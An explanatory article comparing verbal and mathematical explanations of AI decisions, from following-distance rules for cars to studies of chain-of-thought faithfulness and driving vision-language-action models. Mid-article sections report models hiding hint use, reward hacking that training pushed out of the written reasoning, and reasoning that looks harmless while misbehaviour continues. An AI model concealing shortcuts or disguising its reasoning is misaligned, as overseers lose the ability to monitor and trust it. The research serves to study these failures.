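# Explaining AI decisions in words or with mathematical models

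## What separates an explanation in words from an explanation by a mathematical model?

An explanation of an AI system's decision can be a *rationale* or a *mathematical explanation*. A rationale is a reason in ordinary language that either the system itself or a separate tool supplies. A mathematical explanation is a formula, rule set or fitted model that computes, from stated inputs, what the system will do or which actions are safe for it to take. The choice between them matters most where a wrong decision can injure someone, as in driving or in keeping aircraft apart.

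For example, a car brakes behind a truck on a motorway. The rationale is "because the truck ahead is too close". The mathematical explanation is that the car brakes when, and only when, its time gap to the vehicle ahead is under 2 seconds. The time gap is the distance to that vehicle divided by the car's speed. When the car braked, it was travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the truck was 32 metres ahead, so the gap was 32 / 20 = 1.6 seconds.

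Both accounts fit what happened, but the rule also gives precise predictions for other cases. Anyone can use it to work out that the car will not brake at 41 metres when travelling at 20 m/s, where the gap is 2.05 seconds, or at 32 metres when travelling at 15 m/s. If someone records the car braking at 41 metres at 20 m/s, either a sensor misread the distance or the rule is wrong about this car. The rationale fits either outcome, because 41 metres can be called too close if the car brakes and far enough if it doesn't. Apart from braking on an empty road, the car could do little that would count against the rationale.

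Drivers disagree about what "too close" means. In a poll by National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major A-roads, around a third of respondents thought one or two car lengths was enough. At 50 mph, a gap of 7.5 metres lasts about 0.34 seconds, while the organisation's figure for that speed is 2.4 seconds, or 53 metres. Three-quarters of respondents said they had not driven too close in the previous three months, yet cameras on one stretch of the M1 recorded 60,343 cases in a year. Both figures could be accurate, since a motorway carries many drivers and a quarter of respondents did not deny driving too close. But some of the drivers recorded may have thought their distance was fine.

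### Controllers, loops and specifications

The car's *controller*, or policy, is the function that turns what the car observes into its next action, such as braking. *eXplainable AI for data driven control* (Porcari, Materassi and Formentin, 2025) writes it as u = φ(y), where y stands for the measured signals (here distance and speed), u for the control signal (here the brake) and φ for the controller. The 2-second rule is a very simple φ, but φ can also be a neural network with millions of parameters.

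A controller works in a *closed loop*, so each action changes the situation it observes next. Suppose the truck holds its 20 m/s and the car brakes at 2 m/s². After t seconds the distance is 32 + t² metres and the car's speed is 20 − 2t metres per second, so the gap reaches 2 seconds after about a second and a half, at a distance of roughly 34 metres. The car then releases the brake, although at its original speed it would have braked at that distance, because the gap would have been only 1.7 seconds. A passenger who thought "too close" referred only to distance would find this erratic. Porcari and colleagues make the general point that most explanation methods were built for single, static predictions, and so leave out how a controller's decisions and the machine's motion affect each other over time.

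A *specification* states precisely what a system must or must not do, so that someone can check the system's behaviour against it. "Whenever there is a vehicle ahead, the time gap is at least 2 seconds" is a specification. It is different from the braking rule, although both use 2 seconds. The car in the example followed its braking rule but still broke the specification, because the gap had already shrunk to 1.6 seconds when it braked.

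Traffic law rarely comes in this form. *TR2MTL* (2024), which describes a tool for translating traffic rules into logic, gives "safe distance" as an example of a phrase whose meaning can vary with the driver's preference. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, argue that a car cannot take a traffic rule into account when planning, and nobody can monitor compliance in testing, unless the rule has a formal version. They wrote a set of rules for dual carriageways in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) note in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, that a planner can directly enforce any rule written as an inequality, such as d ≥ d_min for following distance. Some temporal logics also return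 a number for how far a car is inside or outside a rule's limit. In the braking example, the simplest such number is the gap in seconds minus 2, which is −0.4 at 32 metres and +0.05 at 41.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether an explanation correctly describes what went on inside the car is a separate question from what the explanation commits to. The standard terms for discussing this come from research on language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's decision, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In one of their examples, one component makes the decision and a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies the reason. The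 generator's reasons will tend to sound right because it learned to imitate those explanations, but nothing guarantees that they match what the first component did. A car with this design could brake for a shadow on the road and report that the truck was too close.

Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An odd-sounding explanation would at least have made the judge wary.

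Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users do better work with the explanation does not test it either, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a fictional case. A system highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and their results improve, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with any answer.

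A mathematical explanation that computes decisions has the advantage that anyone can run it on the same inputs as the original system and measure how often the two agree. Researchers call this score *fidelity*. The nearest equivalent for an explanation in words is to show people the input and the explanation and ask them to predict the decision.

Fidelity is still weaker than faithfulness. Suppose the car's real controller is a neural network that brakes whenever the truck's image in the camera exceeds a certain width. If every test takes place at 20 m/s behind trucks of one size, that width can correspond to exactly 40 metres, and the 2-second rule will match the network on every trial. But at 10 m/s and a distance of 32 metres, the gap is 3.2 seconds, so the rule predicts no braking, while the network brakes. Jacovi and Goldberg list the idea that models which make the same predictions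 must reason the same way as an assumption behind much of the field's testing. In the camera example, whether the predictions match depends on which situations the tests include.

They also ask researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere, and it is more useful to ask how far one can rely on it for a given task or range of inputs. Nobody has settled how to measure that. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. The indirect tests they use rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

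### Three roles for a formula

The 2-second rule could stand in several relations to the car, and people use the word "explanation" for all of them.

A model that explains a car's decisions may also be the controller that makes them. Manas and colleagues report that some planners for automated cars run on explicit rules such as "if the light is red, decelerate to a stop", so the explanation is also the code that works the brake. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, list truthfulness as a benefit of this arrangement and possibly weaker performance as a drawback. Such an explanation seems faithful by design, though Jacovi and Goldberg insist that somebody has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Cars give a particular reason for caution, because a figure the rule uses, such as 32 metres, may come from a neural network that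 reads camera images, and the rule doesn't explain how the network arrived at it. Weld and Bansal similarly point out that one cannot trust a proof whose premises may be false.

Alternatively, the controller is a neural network and the rule is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model fitted to the network's behaviour so that people have something to inspect. Porcari and colleagues describe many such methods as a two-step procedure. The analyst first picks a simpler model from a class that people can interpret, then reads off quantities that describe the original. In their own method, these quantities show how heavily the controller weighs errors against effort. An engineer can do this with whatever controller performs best, but Weld and Bansal point out that the explanation inherently differs from the way the system operates. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and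 safety*, a guide for the British public sector, warns that surrogates can misrepresent the original model for some inputs and mislead people there. For example, a 2-second rule fitted to dry motorway driving might be badly wrong in town.

The rule can also sit outside the controller and restrict it, however the controller works inside. Engineers call a component that blocks unsafe actions a *shield*. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a related design, in which a large language model makes driving decisions and a separate step verifies them against formal traffic rules, including one that computes a safe distance from the speeds and braking limits of both vehicles. The verification is separate because the model might interpret the rules ambiguously if they were only included in its instructions. The safe-distance formula explains why the car may not go closer, but not why the language model proposed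 going closer.

What a mismatch means depends on the rule's role. Suppose the car brakes at 41 metres and the sensors were accurate. If the rule is supposed to be the controller, either the car has a fault or somebody has published the wrong rule. If the rule is a surrogate, the explanation has failed, though the car may be fine. If the rule is a safety limit, nothing is wrong, since a car may brake earlier than a limit requires.

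### Who uses the explanation

A passenger needs to understand the explanation. Leslie's guide calls for plain language that refers to everyday practice rather than the technical terms of the model. Weld and Bansal define intelligibility more exactly, as the degree to which a person can predict how a change in a model's input will change its output. By that standard, the 2-second rule is quite intelligible to anyone who can divide. Weld and Bansal also draw on psychological research to argue that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. If a passenger wants to know why the car braked instead of changing lanes, neither the rule nor "the truck was too close" answers the question.

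An auditor needs a requirement specific enough to test, and a formula can provide one where the word "safe" alone does not. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without further input from the driver, first requires "a safe following distance". For speeds up to 60 km/h, it then defines the minimum as d_min = v × t, where v is the car's speed and t is a time gap from a table. At 60 km/h, the table gives a passenger car 1.6 seconds, so the minimum is 26.7 metres. The manufacturer has to demonstrate compliance to the technical service that conducts the approval tests, and an engineer at a test track can measure whether the distance fell below 26.7 metres.

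Other machines use explanations too. *XABPs* (2025), on automated business processes, lists software systems among the recipients of explanations and gives them logs and symbolic reasoning, while a customer refused a loan gets simple natural language. A machine that acts on the braking rule needs units, because if it reads "speed 20" as miles per hour, it will compute a gap of about 3.6 seconds and not brake. It needs the result quickly, since at 20 m/s the car covers 2 metres every tenth of a second. It also needs error bounds, because if the distance sensor can be off by 2 metres either way, a reading of 41 metres means a gap anywhere from 1.95 to 2.15 seconds, and it is uncertain whether the rule requires braking.

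### Precise words and poor formulas

Words are not inherently less exact than formulas. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the official guidance for British roads, advises drivers to leave "enough space" to pull up safely and, on high-speed roads, to allow "at least a two-second gap". Both instructions are in plain English, but a driver can check the second by counting slowly to two after the vehicle ahead passes a lamp post.

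A formula can be a poor description. Leslie calls even a neural network with a hundred million parameters a "mathematical glass box", because it is a fixed series of operations that can all be inspected. The network is transparent in that formal sense, and a reader could use a complete printout of it to predict the car's braking without error, but would not learn from it why the car brakes. Weld and Bansal see a central tension between concise and accurate explanations, and the printout is at the accurate extreme.

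Short formulas have the opposite problem of leaving things out. The Highway Code recommends at least doubling the gap on wet roads and increasing it up to tenfold on ice, which at 20 m/s could mean 400 metres. The 2-second rule alone is dangerously wrong on ice, while "enough space to pull up safely" is still correct. Two exact rules can also conflict. A car travelling at 60 km/h, 30 metres behind another, has a gap of 1.8 seconds, which satisfies the UN regulation's table but not the Highway Code's 2-second rule.

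Someone who turns a vague rule into a formula therefore has to settle questions that the words left open. One option is to mark where the rule is vague. A report in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes how engineers and a law firm formalised 111 German traffic rules for motorway driving. Because the rules contain vague terms, the team wrote two versions of each, one to detect driving that certainly complies and one to detect driving that certainly violates the rule. Driving that triggers neither version falls in the range that the law's wording leaves open.

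## How often do a language model's stated reasons omit what decided its answer?

With language models, researchers can stage something close to the made-up case of the car that brakes for a shadow and reports a truck, and count how often it happens. Many of these models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning text, before they answer, and readers tend to take it as the reason for the answer. If an experimenter plants something in the question that changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Very often it doesn't, although the rate varies greatly with the model, the planted material and the counting method.

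### The hint test

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer, say A. The experimenter then asks the same question with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model now answers C, the hint is the likely cause, because nothing else in the question has changed. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the chain of thought and decides whether it mentions the professor.

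The score covers only questions where the model switched to the hinted option, because a hint that didn't change the answer didn't decide it. If a hint changes 200 answers and the judge finds it acknowledged in 50 of those 200 chains of thought, the model scores 25%. A few answers may change by chance, since language models normally choose their words with some randomness, and those cases make a model look less faithful than it is.

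*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. Their prompts contained worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. When it led a model to a wrong option, the model still wrote a detailed argument for that option.

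### Rates from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, points out that the unfaithful chains of thought in that study were longer than the faithful ones, so the models probably didn't leave out the hints for lack of space.

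Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with the randomness in their word choice turned off. Each model answered 498 exam questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the hinted runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints (which appeal to what a user believes) 53.9% of the time, but consistency hints (which suggest that the model has already given a certain answer) only 35.5% of the time.

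These rates refer to the chain of thought, which many products hide or shorten. Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. The gap may also arise because final answers are short and because a keyword search counts passages where the model mentions the hint without admitting it followed it. People who see only the final answer usually get no warning that the hint influenced it.

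*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a lower figure from 11 models. In 1,908 trials with ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint 394 times, or 20.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 2.0% of its trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.5%. But Mehta counted every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so 20.7% is not comparable with Chen's 25%. Mehta also counted acknowledgements leniently, accepting phrases like "note that".

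Mehta also tried to get fuller reasons from the models. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning raised the rate to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised it to 100%, but also lowered their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made their reasons unfaithful in a different way, since they now reported hints in 68.2% of control trials that contained none.

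Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and the models answered yes in 99.4% of replies. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hint and chosen not to report it. That doesn't follow, because the original question was still in the conversation, and a model could have found the hint only when asked about it.

Estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges a hint vary so much that a single rate means little. Chen and colleagues put it at 39%, Chua and Evans at 59% and Mehta, counting all trials, at 32.3%. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The scoring method also affects the rate. In earlier work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. These studies used models from early 2026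 or before, so the rates are better evidence of a type of failure than of how any current product behaves.

The approach also works with pictures, from which the experimenter removes an object. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests eight open-source models on more than 5,000 pairs of images. The images in each pair are identical except that editing software has removed one object, such as a backpack, from one of them. The paper measures the effect of the removal as half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities. If a model gives three answers 70%, 20% and 10% before the edit and 30%, 50% and 20% after it, the shift is (40 + 30 + 10) / 2 = 40 percentage points. Faithful explanations should be more likely to mention the object when the shift is larger. The chains of thought did not follow this pattern reliably.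 Some left out an object whose removal had shifted the probabilities a great deal, and others mentioned one that had hardly mattered. Explanations that the models wrote after answering tracked the shifts better than the reasoning they wrote beforehand. Models that drive cars from camera images could fail in the same way.

### Deleting and corrupting the reasoning

A hint test can only detect a cause that researchers thought to plant. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question unchanged and altered the model's reasoning instead. They had a 175-billion-parameter language model write a chain of thought, cut it off after each sentence, and asked for the answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after the first of four sentences, the answer was settled before the other three.

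In another version, the experimenters put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question stated that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly got 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, but not in the question, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, and it chose 4.67%. The written steps clearly affected the answer in this case.

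Lanham and colleagues found that a model's answers often didn't depend on its written reasoning. On three sets of school science questions, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. They suspect that the model relied on its written reasoning when it couldn't answer well without it. On AQuA it got 28% right without a chain of thought and 43% with one, while on the easiest science set it got 96% right either way. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, didn't fit this pattern. Written reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one point, yet the answers depended on it more than on any other set except AQuA.

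On most of the tasks studied, larger and more capable models depended less on their written reasoning. This may be because stronger models can answer more questions without writing anything down. The result gives little reason to think that unfaithfulness will disappear as models improve.

If deleting or altering part of the reasoning text doesn't change the answer, the model didn't need that text, but the text might still correctly describe a calculation that took place inside the model. A changed answer isn't conclusive either. Barez and colleagues note that a passage with a deleted or altered step may be unlike anything the model would write, and that this alone could change the answer. The deletion test measures whether the reasoning text affects the answer, while the hint test measures whether the text names one particular cause, so a chain of thought can pass either test and fail the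 other.

### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues set out four conditions that cover both tests. In one of their examples, a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. In its chain of thought, it calculates that the hypotenuse is 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30 cm.

- *Causal relevance*: each step has to matter. If the model would still answer 30 after someone replaced "the hypotenuse is 13" with its negation, the step was irrelevant.
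- *Causal dependence*: the answer has to come from the reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model answers 32 without mentioning it. The answer then came from the planted line, however good the geometry before it.
- *Completeness*: the text has to disclose every factor that was critical to the answer. It doesn't have to report every internal operation.
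- *Soundness*: the steps have to meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.

Barez and colleagues call these four conditions jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. If a model reaches its answer by a fallacy, an accurate account has to include the fallacy. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, soundness is a separate virtue, so faithfulness depends only on the other three conditions.

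Completeness is the hardest to meet, and Barez and colleagues think this may be because of how the models compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which many components process the text at the same time. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these mechanisms, describes a study in which a model worked towards an answer both directly from the question and through its written steps, and the two routes merged in its later layers. Because a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences, Barez and colleagues argue that it can capture at most one of the many routes that contribute to an answer. They describe it as a selective and often lossy projection of the computation.

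Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found some components that calculate and others that work like a lookup table, with entries such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

But the previous paragraph described both routes in one sentence, so language can describe two things happening at once. The model's account left out the lookup, and the researchers had to examine the network's internals to find it. Parallel computation therefore explains why a chain of thought easily misses things, but it doesn't rule out an honest summary, especially as a complete explanation needs only the critical factors. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from small models and may not carry over perfectly to larger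 ones. Training has partly fixed the problem. In work by Tanneru and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues cite, models penalised for inconsistent explanations often went back to plausible but non-causal ones on complex problems.

Researchers often rely on chains of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that had "chain-of-thought" or a similar term in the abstract, and had GPT-4o sort them by how they used it. In 217 of them (21.7%), the method or the safety argument depended on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation, for instance because the researchers diagnosed errors by reading it. The share was 38% among the 37 papers on autonomous systems and 40% among the 35 on medicine, but these groups are so small that a single paper changes either share by almost three points. The central claims of the 217 papers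 would fail if their chains of thought were unfaithful, but the count doesn't establish whether they were.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Nobody had given the models in the hint tests a reason to leave anything out, but training can do so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work otherwise.

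Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while the features of solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have thought the model was improving while it was getting worse.

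Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the 36.4% figure doesn't measure how often Argon itself leaves hacking unmentioned. Still, companies that notice alarming reasoning will be tempted to train it away, and the result is a serious warning that this may remove the words without stopping the behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models similarly learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave. Google's stated policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

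### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any summary of a large computation leaves things out, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may still correctly describe the rest of what led to the answer. They repeated the usual test on three small models, using a professor's opinion, a metadata tag and a visual marker as hints. The test labelled at least 80% of the cases unfaithful, and they then examined those cases in other ways.

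Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. Another test altered the models themselves so that they "unlearned" one reasoning step at a time. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested contained a step whose removal changed the answer. This is a lenient standard, since one influential step is enough for the whole text to count as faithful. Still, it shows that a chain of thought can influence the answer even when it omits a hint.

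Their next argument is weaker. If a model leaves out the hint merely because it is summarising, they reason, then it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. They therefore estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts mentions it. If *c* out of *n* sampled chains of thought mention the hint, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, the chance for Google's gemma-3-4b rose to nearly 90% at 16 attempts.

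A high rate of mentions over 16 attempts can still mean a low rate for any single attempt. If every attempt had the same 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of the 16 would do so about 90% of the time, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user reads only one explanation and cannot know which of the 16 would have included the mention. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and for the metadata and visual hints, extra attempts made little difference in any of the three. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, this lack of improvement suggests real unfaithfulness.

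Their most interesting result comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the influence a hint has through the reasoning text from the influence it has directly. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer, given question x and chain of thought c. Adding the hint turns the question into x_h, and the model then writes a different chain of thought, c_h. The two effects are averages over many questions:

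- direct effect: p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect: p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The experimenters measure the indirect effect by giving the model the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote when it could see the hint. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% with no hint and the model's original reasoning. If adding the hint while keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If removing the hint and using the reasoning written with it gives 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points.

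With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and in some settings it was larger than the direct effect. So the chains of thought helped produce the answers, rather than only justifying conclusions that were already fixed. But they never named the professor whose influence they passed on, so they do well on causal relevance but badly on completeness.

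Zaman and Srivastava also report that their judge was right only 36% of the time when it marked a chain of thought as mentioning the hint, and that it found only 31% of the real mentions. Their 80% figure may therefore be too high, although their main findings held up when they kept only chains of thought that didn't contain the hint's words. Chen and colleagues used a different set-up, so their rates may not share this flaw, but it is a good reason to distrust small differences between studies.

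### When a model has to reason in text

Another reply is that on hard problems, the chain of thought is part of the computation. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it produces output. Some problems, such as working out whether two points in a network are connected, need more steps as they grow. Pan and colleagues explain that a model can get round this limit by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back in, which gives it another pass through its layers. If the model has to write down the steps to solve the problem, a reader can follow them too.

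This fits the AQuA results and also explains why models in hint tests so often leave the hint out of their stated reasons. A model given the answer doesn't need to work it out, so its written reasoning can contain anything. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where following a hint earned a reward, the models learned to exploit the hint but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Exploiting a hint takes no planning, but an elaborate deception probably would, and Barez and colleagues accept that some misbehaviour is complex enough to leave traces in the reasoning.

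Outside the laboratory, nobody knows which questions a model can answer by a shortcut. A model that has learned a misleading pattern from its training data has in effect been given a hint, and it will answer without needing its written steps.

Even when a model needs to write text to reach its answer, the words may not mean what they appear to mean. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved hard problems after writing only rows of dots, apparently because they needed just the extra passes through the network. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave their model dots in place of reasoning. According to Barez and colleagues, the models that benefited most had received special training for it. For now, this possibility depends on training, and these studies show no sign that ordinary models routinely use text this way.

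### What a partial account is good for

A chain of thought can be useful without being complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument, and it may well be right, but the doctor would not learn from it whether the model will copy from the wrong case next time.

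Chains of thought are better used for monitoring. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned 63.6% of its shortcuts, so someone reading its reasoning could have caught many of them. A mention of a shortcut is a strong reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model took none, and weaker still if training has penalised such mentions.

The evidence favours Barez and colleagues' view that a chain of thought can't serve as an explanation by itself. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false, and they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. But people want an explanation partly so that they can predict what the system would do in a slightly different situation. Someone who reads a chain of thought that never mentions the professor's opinion will expect the same answer if that opinion is deleted.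 In the cases that a hint test counts as omissions, the model gave a different answer without the opinion.

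## Does a driving model's stated reason determine how the car moves?

A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, briefly states what it will do and why, and produces a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, can write "Nudge right due to the stopped truck" and then output a path for the next 6.4 seconds. A passenger would naturally read the sentence as the reason for the path. Researchers can edit the sentence and measure how far the path moves, whereas hint tests can only record whether an answer changed.

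Three studies from 2026 examined whether Alpamayo 1.5's text influences how the car moves. One described the influence as weak, one described it as strong, and one found none.

### How the text can reach the path

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes driving VLAs as working in two steps. The model first draws a text c from p(c | x), where x is everything it observes, and then draws a path a from p(a | c, x). Because the second step also includes x, the path can depend on the text, the images, or both. Engineers train these models largely to reproduce human drivers' paths, and if the images are enough for that, the model gains little by using its own text.

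How easily the text can affect the path also depends on the design:

- *AutoVLA* uses one language model for both steps. It writes its reasoning and then carries on with tokens that stand for small movements of the car. Each new token can depend on everything before it, including the reasoning.
- *Alpamayo* has a language model that writes one sentence and a separate component, the action head, that produces the path. The action head starts from random noise and refines it into a path. As it does so, it can draw on the image features and on the language model's internal representation of the sentence.
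- *ORION* answers three questions in text, about the scene, the important objects and the right action. Its language model then reads the images and all three answers and compresses them into a planning token, which is a list of numbers. The planner works from those numbers and never receives the words.

In some other models, the reasoning text cannot affect the car's path. Manalu and colleagues left OmniDrive out of their study for this reason. In AutoVLA, Alpamayo and ORION, the text can affect the path, but only an experiment can show how much it does.

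### Editing the reason

Manalu and colleagues kept the images the same, changed the text a driving model had written, and had the model produce a new path. They deleted the text, replaced it with dots, swapped in a decision from another scene, negated the decision, or had a language model rewrite it, for example by changing "nudge right" to "nudge left".

Any change of wording can move the path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. So they also tried a harmless paraphrase of each text and subtracted its effect:

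Δ(s) = D(a_edit(s), a_self(s)) − D(a_para(s), a_self(s))

In this formula, s is the scene, a_self is the path the model produces from its own text, a_edit is the path after the edit, and a_para is the path after the paraphrase. D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. Suppose editing the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.2 metres. The change of meaning then accounts for 0.7 metres.

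As a yardstick, they blanked the same model's cameras and measured how far the path moved. These are the average effects in metres, with AutoVLA and ORION tested on one set of recorded drives and the two Alpamayo models on another:

| Model | Text deleted | Dots | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
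| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path moves by almost half a metre when the text disappears, but by only a centimetre when the text contains a decision from a different scene. It seems to need some text in that position without taking much notice of the content. (A negative number, as for ORION, means that the paraphrase moved the path more than the edit did.)

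Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three edits to the content of its reason moved its path, by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, while deleting the reason moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. So the model drives about the same with or without its own reason, but a wrong one can change its path. Perhaps its own reason usually adds nothing the action head can't get from the images.

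Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. The numbers support this for AutoVLA and ORION, but for Alpamayo 1.5 the comparison with blanking the cameras is questionable. Blanking them removes nearly everything the model knows about the road, so changing one sentence shouldn't be expected to have as large an effect. It would be better to compare the path's movement with how far it should have moved if the model had obeyed the new text. For "nudge left" instead of "nudge right", that might be only a metre or two. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.09 metres on average, but the measure doesn't separate sideways from forward movement. A sideways shift of that size is more than half the width of a typical lane, while a car at 20 m/s covers the same distance forwards in a tenth of a second.

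### Does the car go the way it says?

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited texts with their paths. When a model announced a move to the left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA went the stated way in 187 of 202 scenes. On the recordings used for Alpamayo, AutoVLA did so in 66 of 74. Alpamayo 1.5 went the stated way in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo R1 in 59 of 121, no better than a coin toss. The typical end points of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart, compared with about 7 metres for AutoVLA.

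AutoVLA's path barely changed when its stated decision changed, so its score doesn't show that its explanation is faithful. The text and the path probably agree because they have a common cause. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction along with the images, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the text and the path. A passenger could use the text to predict the turn, but couldn't conclude that a different text would have led to a different turn.

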